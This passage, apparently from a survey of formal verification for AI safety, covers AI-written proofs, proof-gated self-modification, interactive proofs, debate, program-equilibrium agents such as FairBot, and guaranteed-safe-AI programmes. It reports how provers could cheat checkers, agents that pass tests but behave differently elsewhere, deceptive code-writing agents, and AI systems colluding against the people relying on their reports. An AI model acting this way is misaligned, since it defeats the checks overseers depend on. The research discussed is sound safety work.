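Larger programs are still difficult to verify. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 159 Rust programs averaging 171 lines. Opus 5.5 proved 89.2% of the specifications for the smaller programs and 50.0% for the larger ones, or 73.0% overall. The next best model proved 18.9%. Proofs about loops and other repetition took much of the effort, and the largest tenth of the theorems accounted for almost half of all the proof steps.

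In August, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set somewhat older models a harder task. Agents had to write the code and proofs for 43 software projects, each with several interdependent parts. The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the projects. The specifications it missed tended to come in clusters that depended on the same few invariants, which it had not found. The grading system also rejected some of its proofs as attempts to cheat.

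The experiment also shows how much it helps authors to choose their own code. The agents proved all 250 specifications when they could choose, compared with 201 when they had to use the standard algorithms. In five cases, an agent replaced a standard algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications.

Other results support the same conclusion. In DafnyBench, a model must add the missing proof hints to 782 programs. The best model in the original tests succeeded on 68% of them, and *AxDafny* (2026) reports a 92.7% success rate. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for more than thirty published algorithms, including an intricate method for finding weak points in networks.

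All of this is conventional software, and none of these benchmarks requires a proof about a language model's weights. For now, the results are more relevant to the other parts of an agent, such as its loop program or a filter that blocks some of the model's commands.

### Self-modifications that carry proofs

Proofs can accompany changes to a program as well as whole programs. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents look for a faster version of an existing program, together with a proof that the two versions are equivalent. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate specification, and the agents can replace the algorithm entirely.

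*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the idea to programs that modify themselves. Researchers built such programs decades ago but found them almost impossible to reason about, because a program could change the meaning of its own instructions while it ran. Amin requires a proof for every change. The design has three parts: the system that changes, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that accepts a change only if it comes with the right evidence. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it.

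Amin's main example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rule for applying a function to its inputs. The gate requires a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one, meaning roughly that whatever worked before still gives the same result.

The expression (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2, which gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) originally has no meaning, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes a number in the first position multiply everything after it, so (2 3 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The gate accepts this change, because (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result, making (+ 1 2) equal 6. No proof of conservative extension exists for that change, so the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

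If every accepted change preserves the earlier results, so does any sequence of accepted changes. The recipient therefore only has to make sure that every change goes through the gate, without predicting how the system will develop. The gate will reject some improvements, as any sound gate must, including corrections to results that were wrong from the start.

Preserving old results is not enough for safety, however. A conservative extension may give any meaning to an expression that had none, so (2 3 4) could come to perform BAD. A recipient who wants to exclude this has to add a requirement to the gate. Amin's design allows different requirements and lets the system change them, but only through another gate one level up. Each level has its own gate, and all the gates rely on a proof checker that the system cannot control. Amin leaves open, among other questions, how much such a tower can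 prove about itself as its rules change.

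## Can a stronger program convince a weaker checker by answering questions?

Proof-carrying code needs a proof short enough to send. SUM's proof was six lines long regardless of the size of its array, but other programs may have no pattern that allows such a short proof. Deciding whether a program with m bits of memory ever performs BAD is PSPACE-complete. If every safe program had a certificate that a checker could test in time polynomial in m, PSPACE would be contained in NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. So for some safe programs, even the shortest certificate is probably far too long to read.

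A checker that may ask questions can do better, provided that the other side can't predict them.

### Asking questions at random

Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give a small example. A stronger program, the prover, claims that two networks of numbered points joined by lines are different, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. No known kind of written proof is short for every such pair.

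The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, randomly renumbers its points and asks the prover which network the renumbered copy came from. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the numbering, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

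The method needs both the questions and the randomness. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary certificate. A checker that uses randomness but asks no questions probably gains little either.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a fast checker exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited computing power and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the two conditions that the checker must meet:

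- *Completeness.* An honest prover exists that convinces the checker of every true claim with probability 1.
- *Soundness.* No prover, whatever its strategy, convinces the checker of a false claim with probability greater than s.

Soundness in the earlier sense means s = 0. Repeating the exchange with fresh random questions can make s arbitrarily small.

### The sum-check protocol

*Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) developed the technique behind most interactive proofs. The central part of this technique, the sum-check protocol, lets a prover convince a checker of the value of a very long sum.

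Suppose a program reads three bits x, y and z, and performs BAD if x is 1 and at least one of y and z is 1. We can write this condition as a polynomial:

f(x, y, z) = x(y + z − yz).

When the inputs are bits, f is 1 if the program performs BAD and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up f over all eight inputs therefore counts the unsafe ones, and there are three. The protocol depends on our also being able to put numbers other than 0 and 1 into f, such as x = 5. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

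An honest prover claims that the sum is 3. In the first round it leaves x open, adds up f over the four values of y and z, and sends the result, 3x. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and tests whether the two values add up to 3. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and fixes x at that number. The prover now has to defend a new claim, that the remaining sum over y and z is 3 × 5 = 15. The next two rounds do the same for y and z:

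| Round | The prover sends | The checker tests | Random draw | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 0 + 3 = 3 | x = 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5y + 5 | 5 + 10 = 15 | y = 7 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 − 30z | 35 + 5 = 40 | z = 2 | −25 |

The last claim is that f(5, 7, 2) = −25, which is 76 modulo 101. The checker can calculate on its own that 5 × (7 + 2 − 14) = −25, so it accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims the program is safe, so that the sum is 0. It can't send 3x in the first round, because the line's values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 3, which don't add up to 0. It has to send a different line, and the simplest choice is to send 0 in every round. All three tests then succeed, since 0 + 0 = 0. But with the same random draws, the prover is left claiming that f(5, 7, 2) = 0, and the checker computes the value as 76 and rejects.

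The checker accepts this prover's false claim only if f is 0 at the random point, which has a probability of 2.0%. A cleverer prover could raise that slightly, but never above 3/101, or about 3%. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so in each of the three rounds a false line has at most a 1 in 101 chance of matching the true one at the number drawn. In general, if f has v variables, the highest power of each is d, and the prime is p, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most vd/p. With the prime 2^61 − 1 in place of 101, the bound for this example falls to about 10^−18.

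The order of the messages also matters. If the prover had known that the first draw would be 5, it could have sent 37x + 32. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 32 and 69, which add up to 0 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is the true value, 15. The prover could then have answered honestly from then on, and the checker would have accepted a false claim.

The checker could have tried all eight inputs. A formula with 100 input bits has about 10^30 inputs, but the protocol still takes only 100 rounds and one evaluation of f. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) verifies the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle.

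### Can a finite program reach BAD?

Adi Shamir proved in *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990) that every problem solvable with polynomial memory has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker. These are also the only problems with such proofs, and they include whether a program with m bits of memory ever performs BAD.

Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, prove the theorem in a way that fits this question closely. Suppose that performing BAD sends the program into one particular state, where it stays. Let PATH_i(a, b) be 1 if the program gets from state a to state b in exactly 2^i steps, and 0 otherwise. A path of twice the length has a midpoint c, so

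PATH_(i+1)(a, b) = Σ_c PATH_i(a, c) × PATH_i(c, b),

where the sum runs over all 2^m states. The program is safe if PATH_m(start, BAD) = 0, because a program that hasn't reached BAD after 2^m steps never will.

The prover claims this value. Sum-check reduces the claim to one about a single random "midpoint", whose coordinates are large numbers rather than bits. The checker then uses one more question to merge the two factors into a single claim about PATH_i. After m rounds, the remaining claim is about PATH_0, a single step of the program, and the checker can test it using the program's code.

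For m = 300, the protocol takes only 300 × 301 = 90,300 exchanges. With the prime 2^61 − 1, the total probability of accepting a false claim is below one in a trillion. (Barrington and Maciel give a smaller error per exchange because they treat all the prover's polynomials as straight lines, but some have degree up to 2m.)

The theorem also covers a program that receives inputs while it runs, because a machine with polynomial memory can still decide whether any sequence of inputs leads to BAD.

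### Who does the work?

This doesn't conflict with the budget theorem, which limits only checkers that work alone. The theorem says that an always-correct checker can take about as long as the program it judges. RACE, the program used to prove it, has to run the checker that judges RACE. An interactive checker gives no verdict until a prover has answered its questions, so RACE would have to run the prover too, and would reach its deadline before the prover finished. The prover still has to do the work that an interactive checker avoids.

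The prover may have to do an enormous amount of computation. Its first answer in the protocol for PATH already involves a sum over 2^m midpoints, which no physical computer could calculate by brute force for m = 300. A short proof that a 300-bit program never performs BAD wouldn't give the prover the values of these polynomials at random points, so a prover with such a proof should send it instead of using the protocol.

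Researchers have therefore looked for protocols with a practical prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes one by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for calculations with a regular structure. The honest prover needs time polynomial in the number of operations in the calculation. The checker's time grows roughly with the length of the input plus the calculation's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that must be done in sequence. A prover that can do such a calculation can therefore also convince others of the result. The protocol doesn't help if no feasible calculation settles the question.

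Cryptographic versions need even less computation, and some are in wide use. But they guarantee soundness only against provers with limited computing power, so a recipient dealing with a far more capable agent has a reason to prefer proofs that don't depend on that limit.

Czerner and colleagues have built iSMC, a working model checker for finite systems. It explores all the states of a system to decide whether a property holds, then answers random questions about its own calculation. They tested it on 53 problems from a hardware-verification competition, all of which it could solve within 15 minutes. The part that asked the questions never needed more than 3.6 seconds, and its probability of error never exceeded 2.54 × 10^−7. To solve the problems, iSMC took on average 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established tool that offers no such certification.

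One version of iSMC saves memory by asking its questions in reverse order. The prover then learns the random numbers before it sends its polynomials, and could cheat as in the 37x + 32 example. Czerner and colleagues accept this for a prover that may be faulty but isn't malicious, and that forgets each question once it has answered. A recipient who runs the disclosed prover on a separate machine could make it forget by resetting it after each answer.

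### Models that prove their answers

A high average score doesn't guarantee that a model's answer to a particular question is right. Amit and colleagues propose *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed, handwritten checker. The checker is sound for every input and every model, so training can affect only how often the model succeeds.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters received two numbers of up to 10,000 and had to find the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of multipliers, here −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor exceeds 6. The checker only needs to confirm that the sum is correct and that 6 divides both numbers.

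Amit and colleagues trained the model in several ways. In one, it imitated proofs that the checker had accepted. In another, it generated its own proofs and learned from the ones the checker accepted. In a third, it imitated proofs that included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding the multipliers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
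|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating proofs, then learning from the checker's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The definition allows many rounds of questions, but the checker in this experiment asked none. The model sent its two multipliers in one message, and the checker's probability of error was zero. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to produce certificates, but not how well models would answer a checker's questions. Each task needs its own checker and, so far, its own trained model.

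A self-proving model proves that one output is correct, not that the model will behave well on every input. Such a proof suits the output filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, which has to compute its judge function itself. With an interactive proof, the model could convince the filter that an output meets a condition that would take too much computation for the filter to test alone.

Other projects do without a hand-written checker. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the prover and the checker are both trained networks, so the method can address tasks for which nobody has written a checker. But a learned checker doesn't automatically come with a proof of soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person as the checker and allows for the person's mistakes, whereas the classical error bounds assume that the checker carries out every test exactly.

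### Two provers that check each other

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems could argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Their main theorem is that a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally.

For example, to answer the question about BAD, debater A claims that after 2^m steps the program will be in a certain harmless state, and names the state it will be in halfway. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of A's account must be wrong too, and debater B points to it. A then names the state halfway through that half, and B again points to a half that is wrong. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks against the code. For m = 300 this takes 300 rounds, and the judge needs neither polynomials nor random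 numbers.

Later results reduce the work a debate requires. The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) let an honest debater win using only polynomial computing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem a debate can settle, the judge needs to look at only about log n bits, where n is the size of the problem.

Debate works only if B can find A's errors and will expose them. Chen and colleagues doubt that people can rely on two AI systems being equally capable and on one of them being truthful. If A and B are copies of the same untrusted agent, both might aim to get the judge to approve that agent.

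Even a willing opponent may fail because of *obfuscated arguments*. A can split a claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, so that neither debater can feasibly find the false one. The 300-bit program poses a similar problem. Nobody can run it for 2^299 steps, so A can invent a halfway state and B can't tell which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that B estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true instead of having to locate the error.

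### What the recipient needs besides the code

All the single-prover protocols above start from a claim in exact mathematical form, such as "This program never performs BAD on this machine". For that claim, the code supplies the rule for a single step that the checker needs at the end. A claim like "This contract is fair" can't be put in this form because it depends on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a formula.

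Chen and colleagues extend interactive proofs to some calculations that consult a person or a database along the way. No protocol can do this efficiently for all such calculations, so they restrict the method, for example to calculations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The prover first commits to all the questions and answers, and the checker then tests some of them at random. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 500 random tests have a less than 1% chance of missing every false one. Tolerance to a few wrong answers is a reasonable condition for an overall score from thousands of human ratings, but a rule like "none of these commands is harmful" doesn't meet it, because a single wrong answer can change the result.

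The recipient also needs a prover. The recipient can run a copy of the agent and question the copy, but it may be unable to answer or may refuse. Anyone else with enough computing power can be the prover, including the agent's developer or a rival, because soundness doesn't depend on the prover's honesty. A failed proof is weak evidence against the claim, since a prover may be right and still unable to prove it, as the small transformer often was.

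## Can agents trust each other by reading each other's code?

Two programs can each receive the other's code before either acts. Each then checks the other, and what one should do may depend on what the other will do.

The LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that reading another agent's code is mostly futile. It makes this argument against Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that blackmails others. It claims that, by Rice's theorem, no agent can reliably find out which decision theory an arbitrary other agent follows, so the AI can't tell whether blackmail would work. The post adds that even clones have this problem, because an agent can't reliably analyse its own code either.

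The first reply is that particular programs can still be judged. Another commenter points to languages such as Rocq, which accept only programs that provably stop. A co-author of CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues objects that if the argument worked, nobody could prove anything about any program. One commenter rejects Turing's proof itself, saying that it handicaps the solver. That is a mistake, because CONTRARY can be built around any solver.

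The post is right about arbitrary opponents, but an agent that would gain from being trusted has a reason to choose code the other side can analyse.

### Cooperation between identical texts

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with yours first:

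| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore imagined the players as Turing machines that exchange their code before the game. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Binmore still considered cooperation irrational. Luca Anderlini and David Canning later proved that any notion of optimal play between such machines faces obstacles. For any program X, for example, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program, so no program does best against every opponent.

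R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself:

```
CLIQUE(opponent):
    if opponent's text = CLIQUE's text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and named the general idea *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two copies of CLIQUE are a program equilibrium because each player gets 2, while a player who submits anything else faces a CLIQUE that defects and gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

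CLIQUE addresses the LessWrong post's point about clones. It compares the text of two programs, which is always decidable, without working out what either program does.

Any change to CLIQUE's text ends the cooperation. Critch notes that adding an irrelevant comment is enough, and that a copy written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. CLIQUE also doesn't help a recipient facing a more capable agent, because their code will differ.

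### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues study a program that looks at what its opponent does instead of how its code is written:

```
FAIRBOT(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with FAIRBOT: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is then a sound checker for the specification "cooperates with me", and it uses the result to decide whether to cooperate.

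Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection and mutual cooperation both look consistent. Let F and G be the two programs, and let □P mean "P is provable", as before. Let A be the statement "F cooperates with G" and B the statement "G cooperates with F".

1. F cooperates if it can prove that G does, so □B implies A. Likewise, □A implies B. Both facts are provable from the code.
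2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both then cooperate. So arithmetic proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate. ∎

Löb's theorem, which prevented a parent from trusting its successor, also lets the FairBots cooperate. The parent needed "if □P, then P" for every claim P that its successor might prove. The FairBots need it only for the claim that they cooperate, and their code makes it true because they cooperate when they find a proof of that claim.

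Löb's theorem can lead two programs to defect as well as to cooperate, depending on which action requires a proof. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the mirror image of FairBot. It defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate, two CupodBots both defect.

FairBots written in different languages still cooperate, because the proof depends only on what their code does. They can also use different axioms, as long as both proof systems include a common core that can carry out the argument.

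FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and offer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. The additional proof needs a system stronger than Peano arithmetic. Proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires proving that FairBot's search fails, which Peano arithmetic can't do without assuming its own consistency.

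### A limit on the length of proofs

As written, FairBot isn't usable, because against a program that always defects it would search for a proof forever. Critch therefore limits the search, so that FairBot_k considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do when paired, and at first all of them wrongly expected both to run out of proofs to check and defect.

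For large enough k, both programs cooperate. The proof uses the general fact that the search will find any proof within the budget, so it doesn't have to follow either search step by step. The only part of the proof that must grow with k is the number k itself, which takes about log k digits to write, so the proof fits within the budget when k is large.

Critch's theorem covers more than copies of FairBot. Write □_n for "provable in at most n characters" and |opponent| for the length of the opponent's code. An agent A_k is "G-fair" if it is provable that

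□_(k + G(|opponent|)) (opponent cooperates with A_k) → A_k cooperates with opponent.

The function G allows longer proofs about longer opponents. If G grows fast enough and the proof system is reasonably efficient, any two G-fair agents A_m and B_n cooperate once m and n are both large enough. The budgets need not be equal, so an agent can cooperate with one that searches much further than it does.

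*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for "large enough", even for one specific proof system, as an open problem. Searching for a proof by trying every possible text is also far too slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, and an interesting proof is much longer than that. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks in Lean that two bounded FairBots cooperate, and also checks many other pairings. It proves what the programs would do because running them is impractical. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents.

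### When FairBot finds no proof

FairBot defects against any program that it can't prove will cooperate, even if that program would in fact cooperate. Suppose an opponent tests every even number from 4 to 10^30 and cooperates if each is the sum of two primes. It will almost certainly cooperate, but without a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the only known way to prove this is to carry out the whole calculation. That is too long for any realistic proof search, so FairBot defects and the opponent gets 0.

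FairBot can also fail to find a proof about a much simpler opponent than this. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Their proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CupodBot, so with equal budgets, FairBot finds its proof exactly when CupodBot finds its own.

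If both proof searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This can't happen, because FairBot would have proved the false statement that CupodBot cooperates. Both searches therefore fail at every budget, so CupodBot cooperates and FairBot, which never finds a proof of this, defects.

For some pairs of programs, nobody knows the outcome. One program in the collection searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. For FairBot to cooperate too, it would have to prove within k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters will fail. Whether such a proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic. A programmer who wanted FairBot's cooperation could avoid the problem by having the program compare its opponent's code directly with CupodBot's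 instead of searching for a proof.

Small differences in the agents' logic can also prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues define a family of cautious FairBots, the simplest of which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Nearly every mathematician believes the second condition is true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it. The ordinary FairBot therefore can't prove that the cautious one will cooperate, so it defects. The cautious one then can't prove that its opponent will cooperate, and it defects as well.

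The theory works best for "modal agents", programs whose actions depend only on what can be proved about how the other program plays. A computer can work out the result of any match between two modal agents, but it can't do this in general for software that wasn't written for this purpose.

### Running the opponent instead

An agent could also skip the proofs and run its opponent's code to see what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy in 2019, which is to stop at random:

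```
GROUNDED(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent on GROUNDED and copy its action
```

When two such programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has probability ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both players cooperate.

Defecting doesn't pay against GROUNDED if ε is small. With Critch's payoffs, an opponent that cooperates with probability q receives on average

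1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q,

which is highest at q = 1 whenever ε is below one half. For ε = 0.05, a constant defector gets 1.1 and a cooperator gets 2. GROUNDED does lose a little to the defector, since it cooperates 5% of the time for nothing.

Simulation needs no shared axioms and works on code that nobody could prove anything about. But the opponent's program must eventually stop, and running it takes as much computation as the opponent uses, which may be more than a weaker agent has. The opponent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Even then, the action an agent copies from a simulation is evidence about one run, not a proof. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that later work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that comparing program texts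 can.

In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted arbitrary programs that received their opponents' source code. Glass reports that analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. The organisers of a successor tournament built simulation into the programming language.

### What if the visible code isn't the whole story?

All these results assume that the program each player shows its opponent is the one that actually plays. Barasz and colleagues call their perfectly reliable exchange of source code "notably artificial". Duclaux and colleagues show that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomize are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

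If both sides were cooperating, either could switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but defects. The opponent would keep cooperating, so the defector would get 3 instead of 2. An agent that passes every test but behaves differently elsewhere has this option, because its opponent sees only how it behaves on the tests.

Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. They also set a level of caution, which is how probable it must be that the opponent is suitable before a program cooperates. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full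 cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, but programs that required certainty needed full disclosure.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen. Duclaux and colleagues are worried about AI systems that are supposed to report on one another, where "cooperation" means colluding against the people who rely on the reports, and they are not recommending more transparency. FairBot's proof covers only how the opponent will treat FairBot itself.

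### Language models as readers of code

A language model can read a program's code and predict its behavior, which is a compromise between proof and simulation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

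| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |

The models evidently did more than read the labels. They date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. But even the best misjudged about one program in eight, although none of the programs was written to deceive a language model and running one would quickly settle the question.

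In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs themselves. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match an agent could study its opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first match, as the agents came to rely on the history of play. The agents still paid attention between matches, since only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

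Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated which kind of agent would spread if agents imitated the successful ones, and found that visible code did not ensure that honest agents would win. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have agents play through short programs because one neural network can make little sense of another's weights, whereas a language model can read source code. A model reads the opponent's program, writes its own in response and revises it after test runs. This suggests a way around the difficulty of verifying a large model. If the model hands a decision to a short program that it can't override, the other side has to read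 only that program.

Glass uses strategies written as short English documents instead of code. In this game, one player, the dictator, either splits a prize equally or keeps all of it. A language model reads both players' documents and determines what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass entered nine strategies and paired each with every other, and with itself, in both roles. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it, won with a score of 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping everything.

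Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. When Glass gave the same documents to two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. That is impressive agreement for prose, but all three models could make the same mistake, and an author who knew which model would judge could write a document to exploit that model.

Mirror follows the same rule as FairBot, "share if the other would share", but doesn't search for a proof. When two copies of the same program play each other, that rule is consistent with both sharing and with both keeping everything. Two copies of FairBot share because, by Löb's theorem, their proof searches succeed. Two copies of Mirror share only because the language model resolved the ambiguity in favor of sharing.

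## What would a proof about an AI system leave out?

Proof-carrying code lets a simple checker establish facts about a program whose author is far more capable than the recipient. Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on such proofs. Their critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that a proof can cover enough of what people care about.

### The case for relying on proofs

No AI system, however intelligent, can find a correct proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, conclude that proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI. They want to extend proof-carrying code to hardware. Chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it meets the chip's specification, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would require a proof before each dangerous action. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to design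 and release a virus would have to get past the checks in the design software, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones.

They also argue that anything less than proof leaves a flaw for an attacker to find, because computers have finitely many states and so any safety property without a proof can be violated. This is right for a closed machine with fixed memory. If such a machine is safe, a list of all the states it passes through would prove it. But that list could be too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a flaw exists.

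Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering a good method, writing the specification, writing the program and proving that the program meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two tasks the hardest. AI systems have since become good at both, at least for conventional software of moderate size. Writing the specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to control with AI assistance, has not become easier as quickly.

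### A world model, a specification and a checker

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a general framework for such guarantees. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *checker* establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

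Some tasks need only a very simple world model. When an AI system translates a program from C into Rust, the specification can require the new program to behave like the old one, and the world model only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A self-driving car, by contrast, needs models of roads, weather, passengers and other drivers.

The framework also accepts an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible. The protection this gives depends on who is trying to cause the failure. If each attempt to misuse a machine has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

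### Where the programme stands in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. *Safeguarded AI*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a programme on the subject to which the agency has committed £59 million. The programme started in 2024 under Dalrymple and set out to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a checker.

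ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of course for the programme that November. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and international agreement on using such checkers becoming less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027.

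ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of world models, and its theoretical work still aims to cover physical systems. But its main demonstrations will now concern software, where specifications are easier to write and most of a program's surroundings are also digital.

### A specification can miss the point

Even a simple specification can leave out something obvious. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

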